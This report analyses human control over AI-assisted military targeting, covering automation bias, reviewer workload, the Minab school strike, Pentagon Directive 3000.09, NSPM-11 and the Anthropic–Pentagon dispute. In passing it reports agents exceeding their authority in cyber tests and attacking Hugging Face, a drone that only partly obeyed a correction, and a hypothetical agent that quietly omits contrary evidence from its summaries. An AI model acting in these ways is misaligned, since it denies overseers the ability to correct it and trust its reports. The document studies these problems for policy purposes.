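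METR wants outside investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether training caused the behaviour. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. Its own work at OpenAI lasted six days and did not cover the agents' training or whether they would have done something worse. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. An armed force could give investigators with security clearances fuller access, but the public would have to take their conclusions largely on trust.

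## What can a human supervisor judge and stop?

In the incidents of 2026, people could stop most of the agents once they understood what was happening. A military supervisor has a harder job, because an officer who approves a strike has to judge whether the target is correct before anything irreversible happens, usually from evidence that software has gathered, sorted and summarised. The officer's chance of catching a mistake depends heavily on what the software leaves out and how much time the officer has to check.

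### What makes control meaningful

The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Its premises were that almost everyone rejects a machine that applies force with no human control, and that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, doesn't control the weapon in any useful sense. The word "meaningful" excludes the second case. It doesn't specify how much understanding is enough, which probably helped the phrase spread among diplomats who disagreed about the answer.

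*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposes a definition of such control. It requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that an attack is lawful. Designers must also have built and tested the weapon for effective control, and operators must be properly trained. Horowitz and Scharre warned against holding new weapons to a standard that accepted ones would fail. Bomber crews in the Second World War, for example, often had little idea what their bombs would hit.

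In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven shifted attention from the operator to the whole system. They set two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Under the tracing condition, its conduct must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

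Neither condition requires a human to approve each action, and approving every action may not be enough to meet them. In the example of the agent that searched a convoy for a hostage, the commander now wants to strike a truck that the agent reported as carrying only fighters. One camera recorded something blue in the cab, the colour of the hostage's clothing, but the agent classified it as glare and left it out of the summary.

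The commander's reason for holding fire would be that the hostage might be inside. An agent that tracked this reason would report even a doubtful glimpse of blue. A language model could do this better than older software, because it can recognise that evidence matters even if no engineer listed it in advance. But it can also settle the doubt itself and never mention it. Evaluators could test for this by running the same scene with and without the blue and checking whether the summary given to the commander changes.

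Tracing is harder to satisfy because it requires one person to understand enough about both the mission and the agent. The commander understands the mission but does not know that the agent discarded an image. The engineers know how the agent tends to summarise evidence but do not know about the hostage. An armed force could train an officer in how the agent tends to behave and give that officer access to the discarded images, but the officer would need time to look at them.

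A supervisor who understands a system may still be unable to stop it. Project Ploughshares questions whether control is meaningful if someone supervises a fleet of drones but cannot intervene in real time. It is just as serious a problem if an officer can stop a system but does not understand it well enough to know when to. Official wording does not rule out either problem. The standard in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and in the draft United Nations text it is "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

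### How people respond to automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system more than the evidence warrants. People may follow the system's bad advice, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias among about 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, then could change their answers after receiving advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore make officers trust AI too much, but the experiment compared people with different levels of knowledge and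 did not follow anyone through training. The participants were also members of the public identifying aircraft in a survey, with no lives at stake.

In a smaller set of experiments, also from 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tried to make the stakes feel real. Civilian volunteers decided whether to fire on targets in a simulated drone mission, then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's advice was random, but when it disagreed with the volunteers, they changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to roughly 50%.

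Experiments on serving officers are scarcer. Surveys by Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, suggest that American officers do not automatically trust AI-enabled weapons and that their trust depends on how a weapon is used and overseen. This is somewhat reassuring, but answers about hypothetical weapons are weak evidence of how an officer would handle the 150th recommendation of a shift.

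In the best-known military case, a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, and killed both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. British investigators found that the crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. The battery also lacked communications equipment that could have given the crew a wider picture of the airspace. Ten days later, another Patriot error killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

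The crew that shot down the Tornado were in the loop and had the authority to hold fire, but their main evidence about the target was the system's classification, which they were supposed to judge. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but if the track had been a real missile heading for their radar, waiting could have killed them. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns, concluded that supervising automation takes more expertise than armed forces tend to assume.

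People can also make mistakes by disregarding correct information from a machine. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Officers therefore need to know when software is likely to be wrong and have another way to check it, not just be trained to distrust it.

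### What a reviewer can do in three minutes

If an agent sends one reviewer 200 target recommendations during a ten-hour shift, a reviewer who takes no breaks has an average of three minutes for each.

Three minutes is enough to read a summary and look at a picture. It isn't enough to request a recent satellite image, compare it with an older one, read the original reports and search for civilian buildings nearby. If these checks take 20 minutes in total, the staff needed for a full review grows quickly:

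| Recommendations in a ten-hour shift | Time for each, with one reviewer | Reviewers needed to check every one fully |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 minutes | 1 |
| 200 | 3 minutes | 7 |
| 600 | 1 minute | 20 |

One reviewer could spend a minute on each of the 200 recommendations and use the remaining 400 minutes for 20 full checks. If four of the 200 are wrong and nothing in their summaries looks suspicious, the reviewer would fully check an average of 0.4 of the wrong ones. The reviewer would do better if the agent reliably marked its doubtful cases, but the agent's marks would then determine which recommendations the reviewer fully checks.

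The same numbers make automation bias more likely. A reviewer who approved everything would be right 98% of the time, and every full check that found nothing would seem like a waste of 20 minutes. Reviewers may also never learn about their mistakes if nobody investigates what a strike hit.

Real reviews may be much shorter than three minutes. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they often spent about 20 seconds reviewing a person marked by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military disputed this account and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

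### Davidovic's argument against relying on final approval

More reviewers would ease the shortage of time, but Davidovic argues that even a reviewer with plenty of time may be judging the wrong thing, because an agent has already made the most important judgments.

She first notes that some people want human judgment in the kill chain for safety, others so that someone is responsible, and others to protect human dignity or the stability of institutions. She proposes that all of them should accept, at a minimum, that human judgment must be a key part of the explanation and justification for what happened. A human's signature is not enough, even if the strike would not have occurred without it.

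If an agent does the data fusion and intelligence analysis behind the choice of target, she argues, four of its features move judgment away from people:

| Feature | What the agent decides | What this means for the person who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Whether the evidence is sufficient, and whether to ask a human | May never hear about a doubt that the agent resolved |
| Interpretation | What conflicting reports mean | Cannot easily see why one reading won |
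| Goal-directedness | Which subgoals serve the commander's intent, and in what order | May be approving a plan for a slightly different goal |
| Memory | Which past cases bear on this one | Cannot easily tell better information from a mistake |

In one of her examples, a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted request for fuel suggests a different number. An agent might conclude that the discrepancy is itself significant. That conclusion could be valuable, but the officer would receive it after the agent had decided what the reports meant.

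Davidovic says that agents take over two kinds of authority: the right and power to make morally and legally important choices, and the right and obligation to form the beliefs behind those choices. She concludes that human judgment becomes ineffectual in the parts of the kill chain where agents do this work, so agents used for data fusion or battle management in lethal operations cannot meet the requirement for human judgment. She does not extend this conclusion to every military agent, and she thinks human control can still reduce some risks, such as errors by image-recognition software that identifies targets for one-way attack drones.

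Davidovic answers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgment when they develop and test the agent, and that several policy proposals already count this as control. She accepts that humans need not decide every step. But an agent divides its goal into subgoals and changes its plans as its memory grows, so in her view neither the developer's intent nor the commander's can adequately explain the outcome.

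Another objection is that people could monitor the agent as it works. She takes this seriously because true oversight would satisfy at least some of those who insist on human judgment. But she thinks the agent would make so many decisions so quickly that people would have to monitor it through another AI system, which would also interpret what it sees. The human would then be judging whether the agents were performing as expected, not whether the truck held a hostage. She leaves open whether this would be enough.

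The last objection is that a military officer still makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic replies with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling a suspect was near a murder, and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer. The police officer leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi, and the prosecutor charges an innocent person. The prosecutor made the decision, but she erred mainly because the police officer left out the video. Davidovic argues that a military officer who approves a strike based on evidence an agent selected is in the prosecutor's position.

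She considers banning such agents but rejects a ban as unrealistic, while conceding that this does not settle whether they ought to be banned. Her main recommendation is to stop treating human judgment as the central safeguard where it cannot be effective, because a nominal sign-off is "window-dressing" that distracts from other protections. She also recommends:

- new testing methods, including adversarial and real-world tests and tests of people and machines working together;
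- stronger oversight mechanisms, including parts of the orchestration layer that a language model does not interpret;
- limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome, based on why people wanted it there in the first place.

### Staffs have always filtered what commanders see

Even before AI, commanders rarely examined raw evidence. Intelligence officers chose which reports to pass on, analysts decided what a blurred photograph showed, and the commander saw a few slides. If relying on filtered evidence makes approval of a strike meaningless, that problem long predates AI and affects much of modern command.

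Davidovic's standard can withstand this challenge because it requires human judgment, but not necessarily the commander's. When a staff officer leaves out a report, a human judgment explains the omission. The commander can question the officer about it, and the officer can face discipline. An agent can also answer questions, but its answers may not describe how it reached its decision, and punishing the agent would be pointless.

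However, this difference does not show that agents make worse filters. Staff officers forget reports, defend their own assessments and tell commanders what they want to hear. An agent might read a thousand reports that no analyst would have opened. To compare the two, researchers would need to give human staffs and agents the same evidence, then count the important facts each left out and how often a commander noticed.

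Davidovic also says too little about approvers who know their evidence is incomplete. Suppose the police officer had told the prosecutor that nobody had checked for an alibi, and she had filed the charge anyway. Her decision would then be a large part of the explanation. The same applies to a commander who knows that a target's file is out of date and could wait for a new photograph, but approves the strike anyway.

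American law offers a partial remedy for the prosecutor's problem. In Kyles v. Whitley (1995), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors have a duty to learn of evidence favourable to the defendant that the police hold. An armed force could similarly require an agent to attach the evidence against each recommendation. But the agent could list only evidence it had recognised as contrary, and the blue it dismissed as glare would still be missing, so reviewers would also need random samples of the material the agent had discarded.

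### The strike on the school in Minab

A strike on an Iranian school shows how much can depend on what an approver knows about the evidence. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab at about 10:45 a.m., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children.

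The only inquiry to publish its conclusions is a UN-backed fact-finding mission. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike. The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission also said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

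The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that the first two stages of the military's damage assessment pointed to the United States within a week. By early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage, a full review of the intelligence, and an official said a separate Pentagon investigation had replaced it. In April, investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command, which ran the operation. In October, officials were planning to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon described the investigation as ongoing (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past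 November midterms*).

Accounts of how the mistake happened therefore come from unnamed officials. CNN and Bloomberg each interviewed several of them, and both report that the target record was years out of date. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence and a separate entrance. An image from 2018 showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises Bloomberg's investigation. The main database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

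*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises CNN's report that senior commanders set aside the targeting platform's alerts to re-verify old records because they wanted to move quickly. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat targets first and did not reach every fixed site in time.

| Possible check before the strike | What it could have shown | What reportedly happened |
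|---|---|---|
| Read the target record | An IRGC facility | The record was wrong |
| Heed the alerts about old data | The site needed re-verification | Commanders set the alerts aside |
| Compare old and recent satellite images | A fence, a separate entrance and a playground | Officials used imagery about seven years old |
| Search other intelligence systems | An analyst's note from 2019 about changes at the site | The note was in a system not connected to the main database |
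| Ask a civilian-harm specialist | Possibly, that the building was a school | No specialist reviewed the site, and no rule required it |

An approver who read only the target record would probably have approved the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* similarly argues that reviewers had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current images with older ones. But if CNN's sources are right, senior commanders had a warning and the authority to act on it. Knowing that nobody had checked the site recently would have been enough reason to hold the strike until someone did, even if they did not know it was a school.

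Delay would have had some disadvantages, since surprise matters on the first day of a war and people can leave a base after the first explosions. But the building would still have been there. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from having to respond to an attack without time to plan.

The pace made it difficult to give each target individual attention. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Staff had prepared many of the targets beforehand and worked in parallel, so that average is not the time anyone spent on the school. Central Command had also cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one.

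### What is known about AI's role in Minab

Senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said Maven Smart System helped the Pentagon choose both weapons and targets in the Iran campaign. Their account does not establish what Maven contributed to this strike.

According to NDTV's summary, Bloomberg's sources said that the Minab site went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff relied on Maven too heavily because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, this is a clear case of automation bias by omission, in which people treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the data was sound. But it is unclear why the staff expected this, and the claim seems to conflict with CNN's account that the targeting platform did contain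 warnings. The two accounts may concern different software or different people.

Palantir, which develops Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's sources blamed human error in March. This does not necessarily contradict Bloomberg's account, because expecting too much of a tool is also a human error.

Reports on the language model inside Maven are less consistent. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators examined whether AI was to blame, and that Anthropic's Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account says that Claude suggested the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted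 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* says that available reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack it. There is no public evidence that an agent planned the search or chose which facts the commanders saw.

The Minab strike therefore supports part of Davidovic's argument. A data error was a major cause, and final approval did not correct it. But people using old databases produced that failure without an agent. If commanders dismissed the alerts, their judgment also contributed.

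More software might have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated comparison with public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for human review (NDTV). Palantir has since modified Maven to re-examine intelligence for inconsistencies that people may have missed. Officers may again assume the tool has checked more than it has. A display that showed "latest image: seven years old; public maps: not checked" would make that mistake less likely than a green tick would.

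### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb moral and legal blame and so protect the technology and the organisation around it. One of her cases is the Three Mile Island accident, where early accounts blamed operators who were working with misleading instruments.

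The reviewer with three minutes for each recommendation could easily end up in this position. If one of the 200 turned out to be a school, the log would show the reviewer's name beside an approval, but it might not show who set the pace or that a proper check would have taken 20 minutes.

Blame for the Minab strike could also shift from commanders to software. A headline that attributes the strike to an AI "kill chain" can make a decision by senior officers look like a software fault. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine holds commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of operations whatever automated tool they use, so it does not let them blame the software (NDTV). Palantir points to the limits of what it agreed to provide. People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that staff who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contracts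 say.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition suggests that a fairer way to assign responsibility is to ask what each person could have known and changed. A reviewer who saw only a clean summary could have known very little. A commander who dismissed an alert about old data could have asked for a new photograph. The officials who cut the civilian-harm team and shortened the time for vetting targets made both failures more likely, well before anyone was asked to approve the strike.

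## What do United States rules require, and where do they stop?

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons requires three senior officials to approve a machine that finds and strikes a truck by itself, but not an agent that searches the evidence, singles out the truck and recommends it to an officer. Yet the Pentagon says its targeting agents will give commanders options, and the Minab strike showed how much harm can follow when officers approve a target based on a flawed record.

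### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest publicly known version is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision made a vague review process usable without adding major new limits on development.

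The directive classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. A weapon that can select its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator could step in. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, but it has to be a particular one, so "those four tanks at the crossroads" would count but "any tank of that model" would not. A semi-autonomous weapon can still do other tasks by itself, such as finding and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to the operator and timing the shot.

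Designers must build both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive does not define "appropriate". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the phrase as requiring broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control. On her reading, an officer could study a valley, judge that only enemy vehicles are likely to be there, and release a munition to hunt for them without seeing the one it hits.

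The wording also concerns what a design permits, which may differ from how people use it. A display that lets an officer open every source allows judgment, even if the officer has three minutes and opens none. Other clauses help a little by requiring the armed services to certify that operators have had suitable training, and anyone who uses the weapon to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision or maximum number of targets per reviewer.

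A new autonomous weapon system normally needs approval twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve it before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research. Among other things, they have to verify that:

- the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for more input;
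- its design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review. The largest is semi-autonomous weapons. The second is weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target only objects, such as incoming missiles. The third is weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles on similar terms, and the fourth is weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Exempt weapons still have to pass testing and a legal review.

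The testing requirements are demanding, at least as written. Testers must run realistic trials against adversaries who adapt and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". When the software changes, they must identify any new "operating states", and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require a full retest.

This approach suits a missile with a limited set of modes better than a language-model agent, which has no such set and can behave differently as its memory grows. The directive requires a new approval if a weapon's algorithms or missions "substantially differ" from those that officials approved, but it leaves open whether a longer memory or a vendor's new model would count.

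### A data-fusion agent under the directive

An agent might combine drone video, intercepted calls and patrol reports, then recommend which truck in a convoy to strike. Whether the directive covers this agent depends more on whether it is part of a weapon system than on how much it decides. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons plus the equipment, people and services they need to function. A missile's fire-control computer clearly fits that definition, but an agent on a headquarters network that serves many units probably doesn't, although a lawyer could argue that it does.

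| How the force uses the agent | Likely status | Senior review? | Directive's testing and judgment duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks trucks on a headquarters network, separate from any weapon | Not a weapon system | No | No |
| Ranks trucks inside a missile system whose operator picks each target | Semi-autonomous weapon system | No | Yes |
| Picks a truck and fires, once an officer has activated it | Autonomous weapon system | Yes, unless waived | Yes |
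| Steers an unarmed drone to get a better view | Unarmed platform | No | No |
| Breaks into an enemy's air-defence computers | Cyberspace capability | No | No |

Therefore, none of the directive's duties apply to an agent at headquarters, even if officers accept nearly everything it recommends. If engineers build the same agent into a missile system, testers have to try to deceive it, and relevant personnel must be able to audit its data sources. Officials also have to document why it doesn't need the senior review.

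Even then, the directive does not specify what an operator must know to "select" a target. In the earlier example of a truck with a hostage aboard, the agent dismissed a glimpse of blue clothing as glare. The officer who approved the strike would still have selected the truck in the directive's sense.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a layer of software that fuses intelligence and assigns tasks across the kill chain. It calls this layer "the piece most often missed" and predicts that it will eventually choose both targets and the means of attacking them. The directive probably doesn't cover this layer, because its duties apply to weapons.

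The directive does address a change of permissions that would make the headquarters agent part of an autonomous weapon. Combatant commanders, who run American operations in each region, need senior approval to modify a weapon system so that it works outside the exemptions. But someone has to notice that changing a software setting has put the system outside them.

The directive does not cover cyber agents. Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon office in 2023, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive. Army Cyber Command started building its agents three years later. Since then, three of the four known cases of agents exceeding their authority have come from cyber tests, so the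 exclusion is worth reconsidering.

Some other rules do apply to an agent at headquarters. The Pentagon's AI ethics principles, adopted in 2020, call for AI that staff can trace, understand and switch off if it behaves in unintended ways. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a software instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires a human to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions and teams to record which models they used. That instruction governs how developers write software, so it has little effect on which truck an agent recommends.

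The defence act for 2026 also orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but not until January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. A targeting agent that serves one small planning cell could easily fall below the threshold.

### Do agents need new definitions?

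Officials argue that the existing rules are enough. One told NOTUS that operators and their superiors, not the software, are responsible for whether the military uses an AI tool lawfully (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

This approach has advantages. The directive defines weapons by what they do, so an agent that selects and strikes targets already needs the full review, whatever software it runs on. Rules written specifically for language models could be out of date within a year or two. Commanders also have a reason to insist on reliable tools, because they answer for the results.

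The official also claimed that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is true only in the loose sense that a person decides to activate the weapon. The directive describes weapons that need no human input after activation and sets out how to get them approved, so it does not support the claim if "in the loop" means approving each engagement.

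Human Rights Watch (2023) disagrees, calling the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants the Pentagon to update its definitions without rewriting them from scratch. He considers the lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

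New definitions could help with cases like the data-fusion agent. The Pentagon could specify that an operator has selected a target only if the operator had access to the evidence for and against it. It could also extend the definition of "weapon system" to software that regularly supplies targets to the people who fire.

A definition that is too broad would also cover maps, spreadsheets and chat programs. The Pentagon claims to have hundreds of thousands of agents, and three senior officials could not review them all. A more practical rule would apply the testing and audit duties to targeting agents and keep the senior review for weapons that fire without an operator choosing the target. But changing the definitions would not settle how much judgment is "appropriate", which is at least as large a gap.

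### The order to update the directive

On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of war 90 days to issue an update. The deadline passed on 3 September. News and web searches have found no published update, so there is no public evidence of any new duty for agents.

The Pentagon may have issued an update without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine. Under an earlier defence act, it must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, but it does not have to tell the public.

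NSPM-11 applies more widely than the directive because it covers all the AI that national security agencies adopt, including agents that only recommend targets. Agencies must ensure that this AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action as needed.

It does not specify how well the correction has to work. The drone in Sahoo's river mission, which acknowledged a correction but only partly complied, might therefore pass as controllable. The memorandum also ordered standard testing methods within 120 days, and these could supply a threshold, but the agencies may classify them.

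Other recent policies put more weight on speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, as Basumallik and colleagues quote it, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This may be true of software that drafts reports, but it is harder to defend for software that proposes targets, because an error there can kill people before anyone can improve the model.

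Hegseth applied similar reasoning to counter-drone systems in September. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish reviewing such weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and that non-weapon systems will avoid extensive review. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which probably makes it easier to approve a system than to refuse one. The hurry is reasonable because troops without defences against drones may die while they wait. The memo applies only to counter-drone equipment, but if the Pentagon extended this approach to targeting agents, reviewers would have little time to find the failures that appear only on long missions.

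The April 2026 targeting doctrine plans for AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it. It also warns that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the Bloomberg story that NDTV carried.

The directive would treat an AI that initiates actions differently depending on the action. If the AI starts a strike, it is part of an autonomous weapon and needs the full senior review unless a narrow exemption applies. If it redirects a camera or shares a track, it needs no review under the directive, although such steps can narrow a commander's choices. The doctrine cautions against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them. The public cannot check this wording because the only edition available dates from 2018.

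A new organisation may soon strongly influence how the forces use these systems. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would build and supply autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January and begin operations by 1 October 2027.

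Creating a full combatant command requires legislation. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate the authorities he already has. One command for autonomous weapons could make it clearer who is responsible for them. However, the command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build affordable unmanned systems rapidly and deliver combat power, with no mention of testing or human control.

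### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

When law and policy permit a use, the company that makes a model can still forbid it by contract. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether a vendor should have that power.

Anthropic's terms contained safeguards against using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. In January, Hegseth ordered the department to adopt a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards.

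The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created this power mainly to keep out suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage military systems. Liang calls the action against an American firm unprecedented.

Anthropic's argument on weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. A developer is well placed to judge reliability because it sees failures in its own tests that customers may never hear about.

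The government's argument was about authority. NSPM-11 stresses that personnel need "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most", and leaves responsibility with the chain of command. Voters influence that chain through the elected leaders who appoint the people at the top, but they have no such influence over a company's terms of service. A force that used models from five vendors might also have to follow five sets of limits during a single operation.

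Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In March 2026, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute while it considered the case. Both rulings were provisional, and later ones may have changed the outcome. They addressed whether the government had acted lawfully against Anthropic, not how far a vendor may restrict military use of its models.

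NSPM-11 resolves that question in the government's favour, at least as policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant exceptions for up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that observers largely see the termination clause as a response to the Anthropic case.

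The vendor clause could improve control in one respect, because the Pentagon would now have to know about and agree to a company's model updates. If a company quietly updates a model, the agent may no longer behave like the one that testers approved.

The clause could also delay an urgent shutdown. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* notes that a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. In July 2026, OpenAI shut down a family of models after its agents attacked Hugging Face. If a vendor found a similar fault in a model that troops were using, it could warn the Pentagon, but officers who might need the model that day would decide whether to stop using it. The memorandum does not require agencies to act on such a warning.

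Contract limits are a weak substitute for public rules. They apply to only one supplier, outsiders often cannot read them, and the Pentagon can buy a different model. But a promise of "any lawful use" protects people only from uses the law prohibits, and American policy sets few specific limits on an agent that recommends targets. Anthropic's terms would not have filled that gap, since the company objected to fully autonomous weapons but supplied models that the military used in its operations against Iran.

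### What Congress may add

So far, Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report to it. Besides briefings on changes to the directive, it requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 defence act also requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving the directive's review, and to give its reasons and the waiver's expected length. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring a further notice whenever the Pentagon extends a waiver, so that an urgent exception cannot last for years without Congress knowing.

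The public learns much less about these reviews. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The Pentagon was little more open by June 2026 (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). People outside government therefore cannot tell how often the review has stopped or changed a weapon.

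Both chambers of Congress have drafted binding provisions for the 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy. Liang and Basumallik and colleagues describe the main differences between the two versions.

| Subject | House bill | Senate committee's bill |
|---|---|---|
| The directive | Pentagon must update it within a year of enactment | Writes the existing review process into law |
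| Human role | Procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Intervention | Largely left to the Pentagon | Supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe for manual control |
| Records | Largely left to the Pentagon | Data and logic behind target selection |
| Failures | Largely left to the Pentagon | A central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

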